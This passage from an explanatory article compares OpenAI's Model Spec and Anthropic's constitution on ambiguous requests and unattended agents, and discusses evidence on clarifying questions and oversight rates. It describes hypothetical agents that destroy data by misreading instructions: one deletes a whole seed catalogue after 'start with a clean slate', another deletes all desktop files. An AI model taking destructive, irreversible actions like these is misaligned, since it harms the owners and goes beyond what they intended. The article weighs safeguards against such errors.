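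A new subsection covers context, including memories of earlier conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. This applies to the gardener who asks about runner beans every week and then mentions a hotel near Millennium Park.

### When nobody is there to answer

OpenAI added most of its rules for agents, which carry out tasks instead of just replying, in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Before a long task, the agent and the user should agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it has to stop and ask, so that most of the questions come while the user is still present. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent first sends a short list that includes a $4,000 budget and the assumption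 that the user prefers non-stop flights.

If something is still unclear later, the agent should "err on the side of caution" and minimise the expected harm from any misunderstanding it can't undo. OpenAI suggests making backups, doing a trial run and choosing actions that are easy to reverse. If the agent is still unsure, it may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result would be acceptable in every plausible case.

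These rules have different levels of authority. A user can't override a root-level rule, but can explicitly override a user-level one. The rule about controlling side effects was at root level in 2025, and OpenAI moved it to user level in 2026. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise an agent to do risky things.

### Anthropic's constitution

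Anthropic relies less on specific instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidance. When presenting it, Anthropic argued that a model needs to understand the reasons for its instructions to apply them in new situations. The company keeps fixed rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour, and none of them covers how to interpret an ambiguous name such as "the Bean".

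The constitution asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. If a user asks what "kick the bucket" means in a story about a funeral, it would be too literal to explain it as striking a pail, and too liberal to explain the idiom and then rewrite the funeral scene.

Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question and working on other things until the answer comes, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. OpenAI's advice on this point is almost the same.

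### Three requests under both documents

Suppose a user asks in a chat, "How many sacks did Clay Matthews make?" OpenAI's guidance largely settles how the model should respond. It doesn't need to ask which player the user means, because it can give both players' totals in one sentence. For "Who is David Miller?", the model can't list everybody with that name, so it has to judge whether asking would be trivial or whether one David Miller is a safe guess. OpenAI gives no number for either. Anthropic's advice on literal and liberal readings rules out very little here. For the Matthews question, Claude could follow it by answering for one player and naming him, giving both totals, or asking which player the user means.

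An average person who asks for "a picture of the Bean", with a capital letter, probably wants the Chicago sculpture, so OpenAI's default favours drawing it and stating that assumption. Two drafts, one for each meaning, would also count as a robust answer. If the user's history points to the vegetable, the model has to judge how much weight to give that history. Under Anthropic's guidance, drawing a legume for a Chicago travel guide would be too literal, but the guidance doesn't help much when the request has no context.

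Both documents address the language model, but in many products a separate generator draws the picture. Even if the language model follows its guidance and writes a prompt for *Cloud Gate*, the generator may still draw a bean.

An agent can misread an idiom in its instructions. For example, the owner of a seed shop might leave an agent to work overnight with the message "Update the catalogue for spring and start with a clean slate." The owner may want a fresh approach to the layout and descriptions, but the agent could read the message as an instruction to delete every existing entry. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives a similar case, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

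The written guidance comes closest to settling this case. Under both documents, the agent should keep the old entries, build the new catalogue separately and leave a note stating its assumptions.

Some invented figures show why this is sensible. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure the owner wants the old entries gone. Rebuilding them would take 40 hours, and waiting until morning for an answer would delay the work by eight.

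- Deleting at once: 0.1 × 2,400 = 240 minutes lost on average
- Waiting for an answer: 480 minutes
- Making a copy first (5 minutes) and restoring it if necessary (10 minutes): 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 minutes

If the agent compared only the first two options, it would delete the catalogue. The copy is far better than either, and it works even if the agent has misjudged how likely each reading is. The agent needs to realise that deletion is risky, but it doesn't have to recognise "clean slate" as an idiom.

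The text leaves more to the model's judgement if no copy is possible, for example when the ambiguous instruction is to send a message. Both companies advise caution, which would usually mean preparing the message and holding it until the owner returns. But waiting could do harm if the message is a warning that customers need tonight.

### Evidence of what the models do

Neither document describes current behaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that by OpenAI's account, its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and the company is exploring new training methods. OpenAI made a similar admission in the 2025 version.

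*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of OpenAI tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. The tests predate the current Spec, and the Spec covers everything from dangerous requests to tone, so an overall score would be little help in judging how well a model handles ambiguous phrases. If one test question in 20 concerned an unclear request, a model could fail all of those and still score 95%.

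Anthropic's figures on how often a model asks questions cover only Claude Code, its programming agent. On very complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's study reposted by the investment society CFA UK. The software vendor Darwin AI gives a different comparison, that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. Both can be true, but the second is more informative because it suggests that the agent asks more when there is more to be unsure about.

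Ratios like these don't show how often Claude Code asks. If people interrupted one task in 50, asking twice as often would still mean asking in only one task in 25. Darwin AI's account of the study attributes 35 per cent of Claude Code's stops to offering a choice between approaches, 21 per cent to gathering diagnostic information and 13 per cent to clarifying vague requests. Questions about the meaning of a phrase would probably be only part of that 13 per cent.

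The figures also count only the questions that Claude Code asked. If it took "clean slate" as an order to delete and never considered another reading, it would not stop to ask, and the mistake would not be counted among the stops. It might be counted among the interruptions if somebody was watching. But new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. The Decoder reports that some form of human oversight covers 87 per cent of an agent's actions on simple tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and 67 per cent on complex ones. People may therefore be watching less closely on the tasks where a misreading could do the most damage.

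In ordinary chat, experiments have found that models from both companies rarely ask about ambiguous questions. This doesn't necessarily violate the guidance, since OpenAI discourages trivial questions and permits safe guesses. A fair test of compliance would check whether the model stated its assumption when it guessed, and whether it asked when a wrong guess would have had serious consequences. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code measure neither. They also can't show how the documents affect the models' behavior, which would require comparing models trained with and without them.

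### Judgement or a fixed rule

The best argument for judgement is that the right response to the same words varies so much. If a user asks for a picture of "The Bean", a quick sketch may be right in one conversation, while a model should ask what the user means in another where the picture is about to go to a printer. A rule to ask whenever a name refers to more than one thing would put an unnecessary question to nearly everyone who asks about Apple. Anthropic accepts that rules have advantages but warns that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly.

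Judgement only works if the model notices the ambiguity and realistically estimates how likely each reading is, and language models are unreliable at both. Judgement is also hard to check. If Claude guesses that a user means the younger Clay Matthews, an auditor can't easily tell whether it weighed the alternatives or never considered them, and the constitution's wording would allow Claude either to guess or to ask. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

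A fixed rule makes a model's behaviour more predictable, and people can test whether the model follows it. OpenAI gave predictability as a reason for writing down defaults, because a model that worked everything out from general principles each time would be harder to predict. For example, a shop owner who knows that an agent always confirms before deleting can safely leave it running unattended overnight.

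However, a model told to "ask if the request is ambiguous" must still judge which requests are ambiguous, and GPT-4o labelled even most of the clear questions in *AmbigQA* as ambiguous. OpenAI points out that frequent confirmations can also get users into the habit of approving everything, which could include the deletion.

Fixed rules seem better suited to controlling actions than to interpreting phrases. A program can detect that an agent is about to delete 400 entries or send an email much more reliably than it can detect a second meaning in "clean slate". A rule requiring a backup before every deletion would protect the catalogue even if the agent had confidently misread the idiom, and the agent wouldn't need to ask the owner anything. No similar rule can stop a chatbot from answering about the wrong David Miller, because the user asked for an answer. The most useful fixed requirement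 in that case is probably just that the answer make clear which David Miller it is about.
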